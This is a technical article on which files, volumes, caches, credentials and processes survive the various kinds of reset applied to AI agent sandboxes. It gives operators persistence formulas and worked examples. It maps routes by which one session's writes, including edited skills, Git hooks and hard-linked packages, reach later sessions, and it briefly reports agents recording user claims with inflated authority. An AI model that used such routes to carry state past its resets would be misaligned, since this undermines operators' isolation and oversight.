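# State that survives resets of AI agent environments

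## What a reset of an agent's environment replaces

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result before choosing the next. Operators commonly run agents in a sandbox, which is a container, virtual machine or restricted process that limits what the agent's commands can touch. They reset the sandbox between sessions so that each session starts from the same state. Some state still survives, for example in a folder on the host machine or in a package cache that several sandboxes share, and a later session can read it.

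The word "reset" covers at least six operations, from emptying the model's conversation to reverting a whole virtual machine. These operations replace very different things, so how much state survives depends on which one is meant.

### Agents, containers and storage

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on undoing agents' actions, separates the model from the software around it, which the paper calls the harness. The harness sends the model a text called the context (instructions, earlier actions and their results) and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Those actions change the environment state. The files and running processes in that state are local. The rest is held by outside services, for example as rows in a remote database, and no sandbox on the local machine contains it.

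The most common sandbox for running an agent's code is a Docker container, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system. It normally shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Cloudflare combines the two by running each container instance in a small virtual machine.

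Every container starts from an image, a fixed set of files. Ubuntu's *Docker storage, networking, and logging* explains that an image consists of read-only layers, and that each new container gets a writable layer on top of them. When an agent edits a file that came with the image, the changed copy goes into the writable layer and the image stays as it was. Deleting the container deletes that layer, and the next container starts with an empty one.

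Anything meant to outlast the container has to be stored outside it. Docker's *Storage* describes the options. A bind mount makes a host folder visible inside the container, so the host and the container work on the same files. A named volume is storage that Docker manages on the host, separate from any one container. A tmpfs mount keeps files in the host's memory, but they are lost when the container stops. All of these look like ordinary folders from inside the container, so it is impossible to tell from a folder's appearance whether its contents will survive.

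### What each kind of reset replaces

Clearing the context is the smallest operation. The harness starts a new conversation and the model no longer receives the old one. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with early text-only tasks, where cutting back the conversation returned an agent to an earlier point. Editing the conversation does not restore files that a coding agent has deleted or remove packages it has installed. It also does not undo a database update, as Guo and colleagues note. The old conversation may still exist as a file. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, stores its session history in a folder under the user's home directory.

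Restoring a repository with Git replaces only part of what is on the disk. Git records versions of a project's files and treats files outside those records as untracked. In its "hard" mode, Git's reset command overwrites the project's files with the version from a chosen commit (a recorded version) and removes tracked files that the commit lacks. It may also overwrite some untracked files, but clearing them out requires a second command, clean. By default, clean skips untracked directories and files on the project's ignore list, which are often build products; the operator has to include each with an extra option. Committed work can also remain in the repository after the visible files are restored, because Git saves a branch's old endpoint under the name ORIG_HEAD before moving the branch. Git does not change installed packages or the rest of the home directory, which lie outside the repository.

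A Git reset does not affect running processes, a problem that DeltaBox, a sandbox built for fast rollback, addresses. Dong and colleagues observe that SWE-agent and OpenHands, two frameworks for coding agents, reset the repository inside the sandbox with Git. Frameworks also run a long-lived helper process in the sandbox to keep the agent's working context between commands. After a Git restore, that process still holds in memory the contents of files that no longer exist on disk. Restoring only the process produces the opposite mismatch, because its memory then refers to files that have since changed. The paper focuses on search, in which an agent tries several continuations from one point and needs each to start from the same state. The mismatch also matters for leftover state, because a process that survives the restore can later write old content back to the disk. In the paper's comparison,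 Git worktrees, directory copies and saved Docker layers capture files without processes, while DeltaBox and two virtual-machine sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, capture both.

Stopping and restarting a container ends all its processes and empties its tmpfs mounts, but keeps the writable layer, including every installed package and edited setting. GitHub's *Rebuilding the container in a codespace*, a guide to the company's hosted development environments, mentions the shell's start-up file as something a user might edit outside the project folder. An edit to that file survives the restart, and the shell then runs it again.

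A rebuild discards the writable layer and creates a new container from an image and a configuration file. Mounted folders and volumes keep their contents. At GitHub, an ordinary rebuild also reuses cached images, and only a "full rebuild" first clears containers, images and volumes from the cache. Old state can carry over unnoticed in two ways. First, according to Docker's *Volumes*, a non-empty volume hides any files the image holds at the same location, so if an operator corrects a setting in the image, the old setting in the volume may still apply. Second, a development container's configuration files and set-up scripts usually live in the repository, and Anthropic warns that anyone with write access there can change or remove a set-up step. An agent working on a mounted repository has that access, so one session can alter what the next rebuild produces.

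Operators who run many short tasks tend to delete and recreate the container instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes starting a fresh container from a known image for each episode and destroying it at the end. This clears the writable layer, as a rebuild does, but whether it clears more depends on how the operator handles storage. In Docker, removing a volume is a separate step. Even the option to delete a container together with its volumes removes only the unnamed ones, as an example in Docker's manual shows. Host folders behind bind mounts also remain.

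Reverting to a snapshot usually replaces local state more thoroughly than the other five kinds of reset. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes E2B's system, which briefly pauses a running sandbox, captures its files and memory, including running processes, and can later start any number of sandboxes from that capture. The snapshot lasts until someone deletes it. A revert restores whatever the sandbox held at capture, so if an earlier session had already worked there, every sandbox started from the snapshot inherits what that session wrote.

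Snapshots also cover only part of what an agent can change. DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, restores files and processes together, but only for the task repository it manages. Its checkpoints leave out other files in the same virtual machine, which remain shared. No sandbox snapshot includes remote services. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Reverting the sandbox removes the report but leaves the database altered. Their system handles this by recording a compensating action for each supported remote change, for instance by saving the original values of database rows before an update. This extends a reset only to services for which someone has written the undo step.

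### Persistence paths as a set

A small definition makes these cases comparable. Let W be the places a session can write, D the places the reset deletes or restores (the reset scope), and R the places a later session reads. The persistence paths are

P = (W − D) ∩ R

P is the set of locations that the first session could write to, the reset does not cover, and the next session reads. These are possible routes for leftover state, and whether any state passes through them depends on what the first session actually wrote.

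The places have to be actual storage locations, which folder names don't always show. For example, GitHub shows users how to keep a configuration folder across rebuilds by putting a link in the home directory that points into the persistent project folder. The configuration folder then appears to be in the home directory, which a rebuild discards, but its contents are kept in the project folder. Process memory also counts as a place, so the same formula covers the Git case. The helper process's memory is in W but outside D, and it is in R if the next session communicates with that process. R should also include whatever the reset procedure reads, such as a set-up script in the repository.

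Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, hold that a reset separates runs only for the resources it demonstrably restores, so a place belongs in D only if there is evidence that the reset restores it. They add that a service may apply a change requested during a session only after the reset, overwriting the restored value. A place that was in D when the operator checked it can then become a persistence path.

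The first formula does not cover programs outside the sandbox, such as backup tools or clients that synchronise folders, which can copy state from W to a place the session never accessed. T(A) denotes the places in A together with every place to which outside programs copy their contents, directly or in several steps. A place x is then a persistence path if it lies in T(W), lies outside D, and T({x}) overlaps R. If no outside program copies anything, this reduces to the first formula. For example, an operator can delete a project folder completely and still see a file return, because a synchronising client uploaded it during the session and downloads it again into the folder that the next session uses. The server copy is the persistence path, although neither session had access to the server.

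### A worked example

In a development container of the kind Anthropic describes, the repository is a host folder bind-mounted into the container, and a named volume holds the agent's settings. Suppose also that a second named volume serves as a package cache for this project and several others, and that the temporary folder is an ordinary folder in the writable layer. The agent can write to all four places, and each new session starts with the same mounts and reads all four. W and R are then equal, apart from process memory, which every operation below clears.

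| Operation | Storage in D | Persistence paths |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | none | repository, settings, package cache, temporary folder |
| Rebuild | temporary folder | repository, settings, package cache |
| Full deletion: container and settings volume | temporary folder, settings | repository, package cache |

The rest of the writable layer, including the installed programs, behaves like the temporary folder. If the temporary folder were a tmpfs mount, even the restart would clear it. The last row applies if the operator removes the settings volume by name. If the operator instead uses Docker's option to delete a container and its volumes, D is again only the temporary folder, and the result is the same as for a rebuild.

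Two paths remain even after the full deletion. The repository stays because it belongs to the host, and the cache stays because other projects need it. An operator can also close a path without enlarging D, either by mounting the cache read-only, which takes it out of W, or by starting the next session without it, which takes it out of R. Read-only mounting works only if it applies to every container that uses the cache, since Docker lets a volume be writable for some containers and read-only for others at the same time. For shared storage, W must include everything that any session with access can write.

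### Intended and unintended persistence

Much of the state that survives a reset is meant to survive. Engineers don't want a reset to delete finished code, and they mount a settings volume so that they don't have to sign in again after every rebuild. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, treats the persistence of agent state, configuration files and installed packages as three capabilities that a sandbox should have. All five sandboxes with reported results in this category passed all three tests.

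The formula does not distinguish what an operator meant to keep from what was kept unintentionally. A settings volume that preserves a sign-in also preserves anything else a session writes there. The people running the agent must therefore specify what should pass from one session to the next. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, did this explicitly in a benchmark of personal agents that keep notes. They restored each run's sandbox from a clean baseline and discarded it afterwards, so nothing should pass between runs. Within each run they held two chats and wiped the conversation history, temporary tool outputs and runtime cache in between, so that only the agent's own notes could carry a claim from the first chat to the second.

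Their results also suggest how errors persist between chats. When the agent had saved a claim the user made in the first chat, later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when the agent had not saved it. The agents chose what to save, so part of the gap may come from models that readily both save a claim and go along with it. But when the researchers strongly instructed one model not to save, its failures fell back to the level of runs without a note, which suggests that the note causes much of the gap. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it. The agents saved these notes deliberately in known files, whereas an error in a stray cache file is harder to correct because nobody knows it is there.

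State that survives a reset can distort evaluation scores by making runs depend on one another. Some benchmarks report the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts. An agent that solves a task half the time should succeed four times in a row once in sixteen tries. If its first success leaves the solution where later runs find and use it, it succeeds four times in a row half the time. More runs create more opportunities for this to happen. In *DDBench*, a benchmark of software repair, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models under two conditions on each of their 31 hardest cases, which makes twenty runs per case that must all begin with the same unrepaired code. When persistence is part of the task, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend analysing the connected runs as one stream rather than as separate trials.

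Credentials that one session needed remain usable in the next. The settings volume in the worked example holds the agent's authentication token, so if one volume serves every repository, a session on an unrelated project starts with the same access. Anthropic's sample configuration includes an identifier for each container in the volume's name to keep projects separate. The company warns that when permission prompts are switched off, a container does not stop a malicious project from sending out anything accessible inside the container, including these credentials. It recommends using tokens that are short-lived or valid for a single repository.

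## What the documentation shows: host folders, volumes, home directories and synced folders

Product documentation shows where a product stores files, which settings apply by default, and what each delete command should remove. It is weak evidence of what happens in practice. A manual may describe a cautious default and a riskier option, but it doesn't show how many people chose the riskier one, and software sometimes behaves differently from its manual. Defaults also change between versions, so a sandbox can run with defaults that the current manual no longer describes.

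### Host folders in Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine with its own Docker engine. Users control the sandboxes with a command-line tool, sbx. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways to give the agent a project, which differ in where the agent's edits end up.

Running the basic run command in a project folder creates a direct mount. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the folder becomes a bind mount at the same path as on the host. The agent can write to the folder, and deleting the sandbox does not undo the agent's edits.

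Those edits are still there when the next session opens the project, and some take effect without anyone opening the edited file. Docker lists Git hooks (scripts that Git runs at events such as a commit), build files, editor tasks and the agent's own project settings, which can define commands that run when the agent starts, so one session can change how the next begins. Hooks are especially easy to miss because they are in the repository's hidden .git folder. Git doesn't track versions of that folder, so its list of changed files omits them, and a hard reset followed by a clean leaves them in place. Docker advises treating files from a sandbox like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor and reviewing them before running anything.

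A direct mount can also let the agent change files outside the project folder. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so if a project file is a hard link to a file elsewhere on the host, the agent can edit that file through the project path. Docker's file-access policies do not prevent this, because they check the path and not the file it refers to. Replacing the project folder with a clean copy does not undo changes to the outside file. Symbolic links, which only point to another path, do not have this problem, because the sandbox does not follow them out of the workspace.

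In clone mode, the sandbox mounts the host repository read-only and the agent edits a private copy inside the virtual machine. Removing the sandbox deletes the copy, so the agent's commits reach the host only if the user fetches them or the agent pushes them to a server first. This takes the repository out of W, the places a session can write, but leaves it in R, the places a later session reads. The read-only mount includes untracked and ignored files, such as password files that developers keep out of Git. If an earlier session with a direct mount left an untracked notes file in the project, the agent can still read it through the read-only mount. The private copy lacks the file because cloning copies only what Git has recorded. If the earlier session committed the notes on the current branch, the private copy contains them too.

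Clone mode applies only to the main project. Docker's *Usage* explains that any other folder the user adds is a direct mount, which the agent can write to unless the user marks it read-only. A user can therefore choose clone mode and still give the agent a writable host folder.

Since version 0.42.0, users can also create a sandbox without a host project folder. Its files stay inside the virtual machine until someone removes the sandbox. Docker calls this mode "mountless", although the sandbox can still mount a shared folder of agent skills.

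### Stopping, removing and resetting a Docker sandbox

The sandbox remains after an agent session ends. If the user runs the agent again on the same folder, sbx reconnects to the existing sandbox, including its installed packages, changed settings and command history. The product also provides a start-up file for variables that later sessions should have, /etc/sandbox-persistent.sh, which every new Bash shell in the sandbox reads. Users who want a throwaway session can add an option that removes the sandbox when the agent exits. If they add it when reconnecting to an old sandbox, the session still runs with all the old state, and sbx deletes the sandbox only afterwards.

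The table combines Docker's descriptions of three commands. A kit is a package that supplies an agent's tools and runtime settings, and some kits come with persistent volumes.

| Place | `sbx stop` | `sbx rm` | `sbx reset` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, settings and history inside the sandbox | keeps | deletes | deletes |
| Private copy in clone mode | keeps | deletes | deletes |
| Directly mounted host folder | keeps | keeps | keeps |
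| Shared skills store | keeps | keeps | deletes |
| Persistent kit volumes | keeps | keeps | should delete |
| Cached images | keeps | keeps | deletes |

Docker says the reset command returns the product to a freshly installed state. The description does not name kit volumes, but it covers all sandbox state and all the product's state directories. It does not cover the user's project folders. The command also signs the user out and deletes every stored secret unless the user asks to keep them, so it is awkward for routine use between sessions.

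According to Docker's description of the remove command, if someone removes a sandbox and creates another with the same name and kit, sbx reattaches the old kit volumes. A script that removes and recreates "my-project" before every task would therefore bring back the same kit data each time, though the rest of the sandbox would be new.

Saved templates also carry state into new sandboxes. Users can set up a sandbox by hand and save its file system as an image for later sandboxes. The image leaves out mounted folders but includes everything else on the disk, and Docker warns that this includes any secrets. Any file that an agent left on the disk before the save will appear in every sandbox created from the template. Edits to the agent's main settings in user-level configuration files do not carry over, because sbx writes new copies of those files whenever it creates a sandbox.

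Two additions from November 2026 make these places easier to find. In version 0.51.0, Docker (2026) extended the machine-readable sandbox listings to all configured host mounts, including those for kits and skills. Version 0.53.0 added a disk report that covers managed volumes. An operator can compare both with the list of places the usual clean-up deletes.

The same release notes mention the host's clipboard, which persists after a sandbox is removed. Since version 0.51.0, a sandbox can copy text to the clipboard only with the user's permission. A process in the sandbox cannot read what is already there, so leftover text reaches a later session only if a person pastes it in.

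### The shared skills store

A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Docker Sandboxes keeps skills in one folder on the host and shares it with sandboxes for supported agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The folder survives the deletion of any sandbox, according to Docker's *Share agent skills*. Docker does not import the rest of the host user's agent configuration, such as hooks and settings in folders such as ~/.claude.

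According to an earlier edition of Docker's *Share agent skills*, sandboxes created with version 0.37.0 or later had read and write access to this folder unless the user opted out. Docker made read-only access the default in version 0.43.0. Existing sandboxes keep the access mode they had at creation, so one created under the old default can still write to the folder. Since sandboxes last until someone removes them, an old one may well be in regular use.

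Read-only access stops a sandbox from changing the store, but the sandbox still loads changes made by others. Suppose sandbox A has write access and sandbox B has read-only access. If the agent in A edits a skill, the agent in B loads the edited version. The edit remains after A is removed, and B loads it again if B is removed and recreated. Docker gives the same warning and advises users to turn skills off when creating a sandbox that should not share the store. It adds that the store does not by itself cause a modified skill to run on the host.

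Sandboxes with read-only access link to the store's entries when the container starts, as Docker describes. An edit to an existing skill is therefore visible in a running sandbox at once, but a new skill appears only after the next start. Some agents also look for skills only at the beginning of a session. A test for leftover skills may miss some that a later session would find unless the operator first restarts the sandbox and begins a new session.

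Users can delete individual skills by name or clear the whole store with the reset command. Importing a skill again from the host replaces its entire folder, which removes any edits the agent made to it, but does not affect skills the agent added under new names.

Fixed settings of this kind predate the skills store. In January 2026, Docker's *Advanced configurations* covered an earlier version of the product that let users mount extra host folders, such as a package cache for use across sessions. That version reused one sandbox per project and kept the mounts from the sandbox's first start. If a user later marked a mount read-only in the start command, the change had no effect until the user removed and recreated the sandbox, so the most recent command did not reliably show where the agent could write.

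### Rebuilds in NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps notes about its user, in sandboxes built on the company's OpenShell software. Its host mounts are stricter than Docker's because, according to *Understand Sandbox State*, every host folder a user adds is read-only and no option makes it writable. NemoClaw records which folders the user added and mounts them again whenever it rebuilds the sandbox. It also reuses the record when a user resumes an interrupted set-up.

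The agent cannot write to such a folder, but it reads the live folder rather than a copy, so it can see whatever another program writes there, both before and after a rebuild. That program could be a second sandbox that mounts the same folder with write access. Destroying the NemoClaw sandbox deletes the record of the mount but leaves the host files in place.

When NemoClaw rebuilds a sandbox, it copies the complete home directory and workspace into the new one. If it cannot archive all of them, it stops before replacing anything. The copy includes Git settings and any tools the agent installed for its own user, which the new sandbox can again run by name. It also includes OpenClaw's workspace files, which hold the agent's persona, rules of behaviour and long-term memory. The agent reads these files at the start of every session.

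The home directory survives a rebuild so that people can upgrade an assistant without losing its memory. Someone who rebuilds to get rid of a fault therefore gets a new image with the old home directory inside it. Correcting the supplied template files does not help either, because NemoClaw writes them only into an empty default workspace. Of the operations NVIDIA describes, only destroying the sandbox deletes this state, so an operator who wants to keep part of it has to back it up first and restore selectively afterwards.

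### Volumes and claimed disks

Volumes cause a different kind of surprise, because clean-up commands leave some of them in place. Docker distinguishes named volumes from anonymous ones, which it gives random names. By default, its volume prune command deletes only unused anonymous volumes, and users must add the --all option to delete unused named ones too. Morley explains in *Update docs/command output for volume pruning* that the command deleted every unused volume until version 1.42 of Docker's programming interface. That version also changed how system prune, a broader clean-up command, behaves with its volumes option. Podman, a container program with similar commands, also keeps named volumes by default.

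| Command | Anonymous volumes | Named volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a container | keeps | keeps |
| Delete a container with its volumes | deletes | keeps |
| `docker volume prune` | deletes if unused | keeps |
| `docker system prune --volumes` | deletes if unused | keeps |
| `docker volume prune --all` | deletes if unused | deletes if unused |
| `docker volume rm` with the volume's name | deletes | deletes |

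A volume counts as unused only if no container refers to it. A stopped container still refers to its volumes, so even the --all option keeps them until someone deletes the container.

Named volumes are usually the ones that matter for leftover state. A new container mounts an existing named volume if its configuration contains the same name, but an ordinary configuration doesn't refer to old anonymous volumes.

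Before Docker Desktop 4.58, Docker's agent sandboxes were ordinary containers that kept the agent's credentials in a named volume, docker-claude-sandbox-data. After the upgrade, the old sandboxes no longer appear in the product's list, but their containers and volumes still exist, according to Docker's *Migrating from legacy sandboxes*. The guide gives the correct command for deleting the credential volume by name. It also offers a general clean-up with the prune command and warns that this removes all unused volumes, which is no longer the default. A user who runs only the general clean-up now deletes the old containers but keeps the volume with the credentials.

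Cloud services separate the sandbox from its disk in a similar way. Google Kubernetes Engine is Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and a pod obtains lasting storage through a persistent volume claim, a named request that the system meets with a disk. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* sets out how an agent can keep its files this way:

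1. The operator creates a claim with a predictable name, such as pvc-agent-1.
2. The sandbox's configuration refers to the claim by that name, and the disk appears in the sandbox as the folder /workspace.
3. When the operator deletes the sandbox, the system detaches the disk but keeps the claim and its data.
4. A new sandbox with the same configuration gets the same disk.

Google's instructions include a marker-file test, in which someone writes unique content before a reset and looks for it afterwards. The operator writes a file with a known sentence to the folder, deletes the sandbox, creates it again and reads the sentence back. The file should survive. An operator who wants a clean start can run the same test to check that the file is gone. Deleting the data takes a second command that names the claim.

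Google also describes a temporary workspace, whose configuration contains a disk template instead of the name of an existing claim. Deleting the sandbox destroys this disk. Both versions give the agent a folder at /workspace, and the disks in Google's examples are the same size. The agent cannot tell the two versions apart, and a person reviewing the configuration has to check which section declares the disk.

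The open-source project Agent Sandbox, which defines these configuration formats, presents the disk template as a way to keep data. Its *volumeClaimTemplates* contrasts this with a container that loses its files when its pod ends, and suggests, among other uses, keeping downloaded packages across agent runs. Google classes the workspace as temporary. The two accounts are compatible if the disk outlasts the pod but not the sandbox, a separate object that can start a new pod. An operator who resets by deleting only the pod would then keep the workspace.

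In a third arrangement from Google, the operator saves a snapshot of a disk and creates a new claim from it, so that an agent can start from an earlier state. The data then exists in the original claim, the snapshot and the restored claim. Google's clean-up uses a separate command to delete each. If the operator forgets to delete the snapshot, anyone who later restores from it brings back whatever the first agent had written.

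Daytona, another sandbox provider, gives an example for GPU sandboxes. It deletes these sandboxes as soon as they stop, so the sample program saves its results in a volume. The program requests the volume by name, and Daytona creates it if it does not exist. The volume is empty on the first run. If someone runs the same program again without changing the volume's name, the new sandbox starts with the earlier results in its results folder.

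### Home directories

A home directory contains a user's settings, saved logins, command history and often tools installed without administrator rights. Programs read many of these files automatically when they start, so a home directory that outlives the sandbox can affect the next session even if the agent never looks at it.

Anthropic's instructions for running Claude Code in a development container explain how to keep its state across rebuilds. Claude Code stores history and settings in the folder ~/.claude. A separate file next to it, ~/.claude.json, holds account details, a record of which projects the user trusts, and the user's personal MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. A volume mounted at the folder preserves the history and settings but not this file. Anthropic therefore tells users to set the variable CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR, which makes Claude Code write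 the file inside the volume. The trust decisions and personal servers then also survive a rebuild, including a server that someone added for one task in an earlier session.

The volume's name determines which projects share this state. If several repositories use the same fixed name in their configurations, all their containers on that machine mount the same volume. A session in one project can then read the session history of another, and a user setting changed in one applies in both. Anthropic's reference configuration avoids this by giving each project its own volume, but successive sessions in one project still share everything in that volume. To separate the sessions, the operator has to delete the volume or start the container without it, and someone has to sign in again. Deleting the volume does not revoke the token stored in it.

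Microsoft's *Persist bash history* configures the Bash shell to save each command to a history file in a named volume, so that developers can find their old commands after a rebuild. Bash saves commands when it is about to display a new prompt, so if a harness runs the agent's commands without an interactive shell, the history will normally contain only what people typed. The agent can still read the file, including any password that a developer entered as part of a command. The volume's name in the sample begins with the placeholder "projectname", so two projects on one machine will share a history if their owners copy the sample unchanged.

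In GitHub Codespaces, whether a change survives depends on the folder it is in. GitHub clones the repository into /workspaces and preserves every change there, including deletions, when the user rebuilds the container. Changes in most other folders survive a stop but not a rebuild. GitHub exempts /tmp from that rule but doesn't document what happens to it instead, so the only way to find out is to leave a marker file there and check whether it survives.

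A rebuild also deletes the links that GitHub suggests for keeping configuration files. Codespaces then reruns the project's set-up commands, and a script in /workspaces recreates the links, so programs find the old configuration files. A faulty setting in one of these files keeps taking effect after each rebuild until someone corrects or deletes the file in /workspaces, or removes the line that creates the link.

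On computing clusters, containers often start with the host's home directory mounted. Apptainer is a container program that many research clusters offer. According to Apptainer's *Bind Paths and Mounts*, its default configuration mounts the user's home directory, the current working directory and the host's temporary folders, /tmp and /var/tmp. *Filesystem Mounts in Apptainer*, from the Norwegian research computing provider Sigma2, explains that the container runs with the user's normal identity and permissions, and reads and writes the cluster's shared storage directly. An operator could start every session from the same unmodified image and still give each one the home directory that the previous session had changed. Because the storage is shared, the next session could run on a different machine.

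Switching off the home mount does not always keep the home directory out of the container. HSF Training's *Sharing files between host and container*, a course for particle physicists, explains that if a user starts Apptainer from the home directory, Apptainer still mounts it as the current working directory, so the course disables both mounts. In the related program SingularityCE, the option --contain replaces the temporary folders with new ones, as Sylabs' *SingularityCE Configuration Files* explains. By default the new folders belong to the session, but if the user also specifies a working directory, SingularityCE creates them there. A script that specifies the same directory for every run could therefore carry temporary files from one run to the next, even though --contain is meant to isolate the container.

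A shared home directory can cause problems even without an agent. In September 2025, developers at TRR 379, a German research consortium, changed their software so that Apptainer no longer mounts the user's home directory. *Prevent apptainer from mounting user's home directory* (2025) explains that Python libraries there can clash with those in the container, so Python may load a version that the image does not contain. An agent that installs a library in its home directory during one session can cause the same clash in the next.

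### Synced folders

A synchronising client, such as Dropbox's or OneDrive's, is a program on the host that keeps a folder identical to a copy on a server. If an operator mounts such a folder as the agent's workspace, the client uploads the files the agent writes, and other computers on the same account download them. The sandbox's network rules do not affect the upload, because the client runs outside the sandbox.

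Docker advises against using cloud-synced folders as workspaces, but only because access to remote storage can slow the agent down. Someone who finds the speed acceptable could easily ignore the advice without realising that the folder is also copied elsewhere.

Whether a file returns after a reset depends on what the sync client has recorded. If a file exists on the server but not in the local folder, either another computer created it recently or someone deleted it locally. To distinguish these cases, a client that synchronises in both directions needs a record of the files that both sides had at the last synchronisation. Beyond this basic logic, products differ in how they handle conflicts and delays.

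| Local folder | Client's record | Server | Client's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| has the file | no entry | no file | uploads the file |
| no file | has an entry | has the file | deletes the server copy |
| no file | no entry | has the file | downloads the file |

If the reset deletes the file but leaves the client's record unchanged, the client treats this as an ordinary deletion and sends the deletion to the server. The file does not return on its own, but people can restore it if the service keeps deleted files for a time.

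The outcome changes if the reset also restores or deletes the client's record. For example, a virtual machine might contain both the synced folder and the client. The operator saves a snapshot at nine o'clock, the agent writes a file at ten, and the client uploads it. At eleven the operator reverts the machine to the snapshot. The file is now missing from both the folder and the record, but the server still has it, so the client treats it as new and downloads it. The same happens if the operator deletes the whole home directory, including the record, and then reconnects the account. A more thorough reset can therefore make the file more likely to return.

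Another computer on the account can also restore a deleted file. If someone edited that computer's copy while it was offline, the service has to reconcile the edit with the deletion when the computer reconnects. A service that prioritizes protecting people's work will keep the edited file and sync it back to the folder.

Pausing the sync client during the session prevents the file from returning only if the reset finishes before the client resumes. Otherwise, the client uploads the file when it resumes. Keeping agent workspaces outside synced folders is more reliable. If a file has already spread, the operator should delete it while the client is connected, confirm that it is gone from the server, and only then revert the machine.

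Some agent software copies workspaces between machines itself. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* describes a "mirror" mode for OpenShell sandboxes, in which the local workspace remains the authoritative copy between the agent's commands. Replacing the sandbox does not clear that workspace, so the operator has to clean the local folder as well. Docker's copy command for cloud sandboxes transfers files once and sets up no lasting connection. A file downloaded this way stays on the local machine after the cloud sandbox is gone, and it reaches another cloud sandbox only if someone uploads it.

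## What the documentation shows: package and build caches

A sandbox that starts from a bare image has to download its packages and compile its code again in every session. Operators save this time and bandwidth by keeping caches outside the reset scope. Some caches also persist unintentionally when they are stored in a home directory that outlives the sandbox. On Linux, the Python package manager uv and the JavaScript package manager pnpm both keep their caches in the user's home directory by default, according to Astral's *Caching* and pnpm's *Store & Lockfile Settings*.

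### Four kinds of cache

The simplest kind of cache holds downloaded packages. When a session installs a package, the package manager saves a copy, and later sessions install from that copy. Anyone can check a copy by comparing its hash (a short value calculated from a file's contents) with the hash the public registry published for the package.

Some package managers also share installed files between projects by keeping each package unpacked in a central store and linking each project's files to it. uv stores packages unpacked because this makes installation much faster, according to a developer's note on the change *Use symlinks for directories entries in cache*.

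Compiled output is harder to verify than a download because registries have no published hash for it. Its contents depend on the machine and settings of the session that built it. When uv builds a package from source code, it saves the result as a wheel, Python's format for installable packages. Dune, a build system for OCaml, caches build results and can hard-link them into projects, according to Dune's *cache-storage-mode*.

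The last kind of cache is on a server. A build service may save a job's files for the next job, and many companies run a package proxy, which fetches packages from the public registry and keeps copies. An agent can add to a proxy without upload rights, because downloading a package makes the proxy store it. A later session may receive a version that the public registry has since withdrawn. Cleaning the sandbox and its host does not remove these copies.

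### One file with two names

pnpm uses hard links (extra names for the same file) to install a package in many projects while storing it once. The file exists until someone deletes its last name.

Suppose a developer's Linux computer has two projects, A and B, that use the same version of a package. pnpm has linked the package's main file into each project, so the same file has one name in the store, one in A and one in B. The developer mounts only project A in a sandbox.

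1. The agent finds a bug in the package and edits the installed file in A.
2. The edit changes the one underlying file, so the store and project B now have it too, although the sandbox had access to neither.
3. The developer deletes the sandbox and replaces project A with a clean copy. This removes one of the three names.
4. The next session works on project B and runs the edited file.

pnpm's *Node-Modules & Hoisting Settings* confirms the central step: under a hard link, editing an installed file changes every project that links the same package. A new project C is better protected. Before linking a modified store file into a project, pnpm checks its contents by default, so the check should catch the agent's edit. It does nothing for project B, which already has the link.

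Whether an edit spreads also depends on how the agent's tools save files. Many editors write a new file and then give it the old name, which leaves the store's version unchanged. A command that writes into the existing file changes it under all its names, including the one in the store.

Installing a file by copying or cloning it avoids the problem, because both methods create a separate file. A clone, also called a reflink, shares disk space with the original until either file changes. Cloning needs a file system that supports it, such as btrfs on Linux or APFS on macOS. Ext4, a common Linux file system, does not support cloning.

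The table shows which method each program uses with its default settings when the store and the project are on the same file system.

| Program | Linux, ext4 | Linux, btrfs | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm 12 | hard link | hard link | clone | hard link |
| uv 0.10.5 or later | hard link | clone | clone | hard link |

uv and pnpm have changed the order in which they try clones and hard links on Linux, in opposite directions. uv now tries clones first, then hard links, then copying, according to NewReleases' *pypi uv 0.10.5* (2026), a copy of uv's February 2026 release notes. pnpm 11 tried clones first, but pnpm 12 tries hard links first, according to NewReleases' *npm pnpm 12.0.0-rc.8*. pnpm made the change for speed, because hard links roughly halve the time it needs to put files in place on btrfs. An operator who upgrades pnpm on btrfs can therefore lose the separation between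 projects without changing any setting.

In pnpm, setting `packageImportMethod` to `clone-or-copy` or `copy` keeps projects separate from the store on any file system. In uv, the safe value of `link-mode` is `copy`, because `clone` can fall back to hard links on ext4. uv also supports symbolic links, but Astral, its developer, discourages them because clearing the cache then breaks every installed package. An agent that edits a file through such a link changes the cached file.

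pnpm's optional global virtual store needs separate attention. With this option, a project's package folder contains only symbolic links to one set of installed packages for the whole machine. Copying would separate these packages from the underlying store, but all projects would still use the same installed files. The option is off by default for projects and on for tools that a user installs globally.

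### Where the store is in a container

Hard links work only within one file system, so pnpm copies files if the store and the project are on different ones. The development container in the first section's worked example keeps its package cache in a named volume and its repository in a bind mount. pnpm would therefore copy the files, and an edit to an installed file would change only the copy in the repository. The agent could still change the cache by writing to the volume directly.

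If the pnpm store is part of the image, the container system copies each file into the writable layer before pnpm links it. Edits to the store therefore last only as long as the container.

Copying can also be faster in this arrangement. In pnpm's test on a workspace of 13 projects and 2,074 packages, with the store already in the image, hard-linking took 2.1 seconds and copying took 1.5, though copying wrote 874 megabytes instead of 366. One project's automated build on ext4 went from 38 seconds to 16 after its developers switched to copying. On an ordinary computer without image layers, copying is the slowest method and uses the most space.

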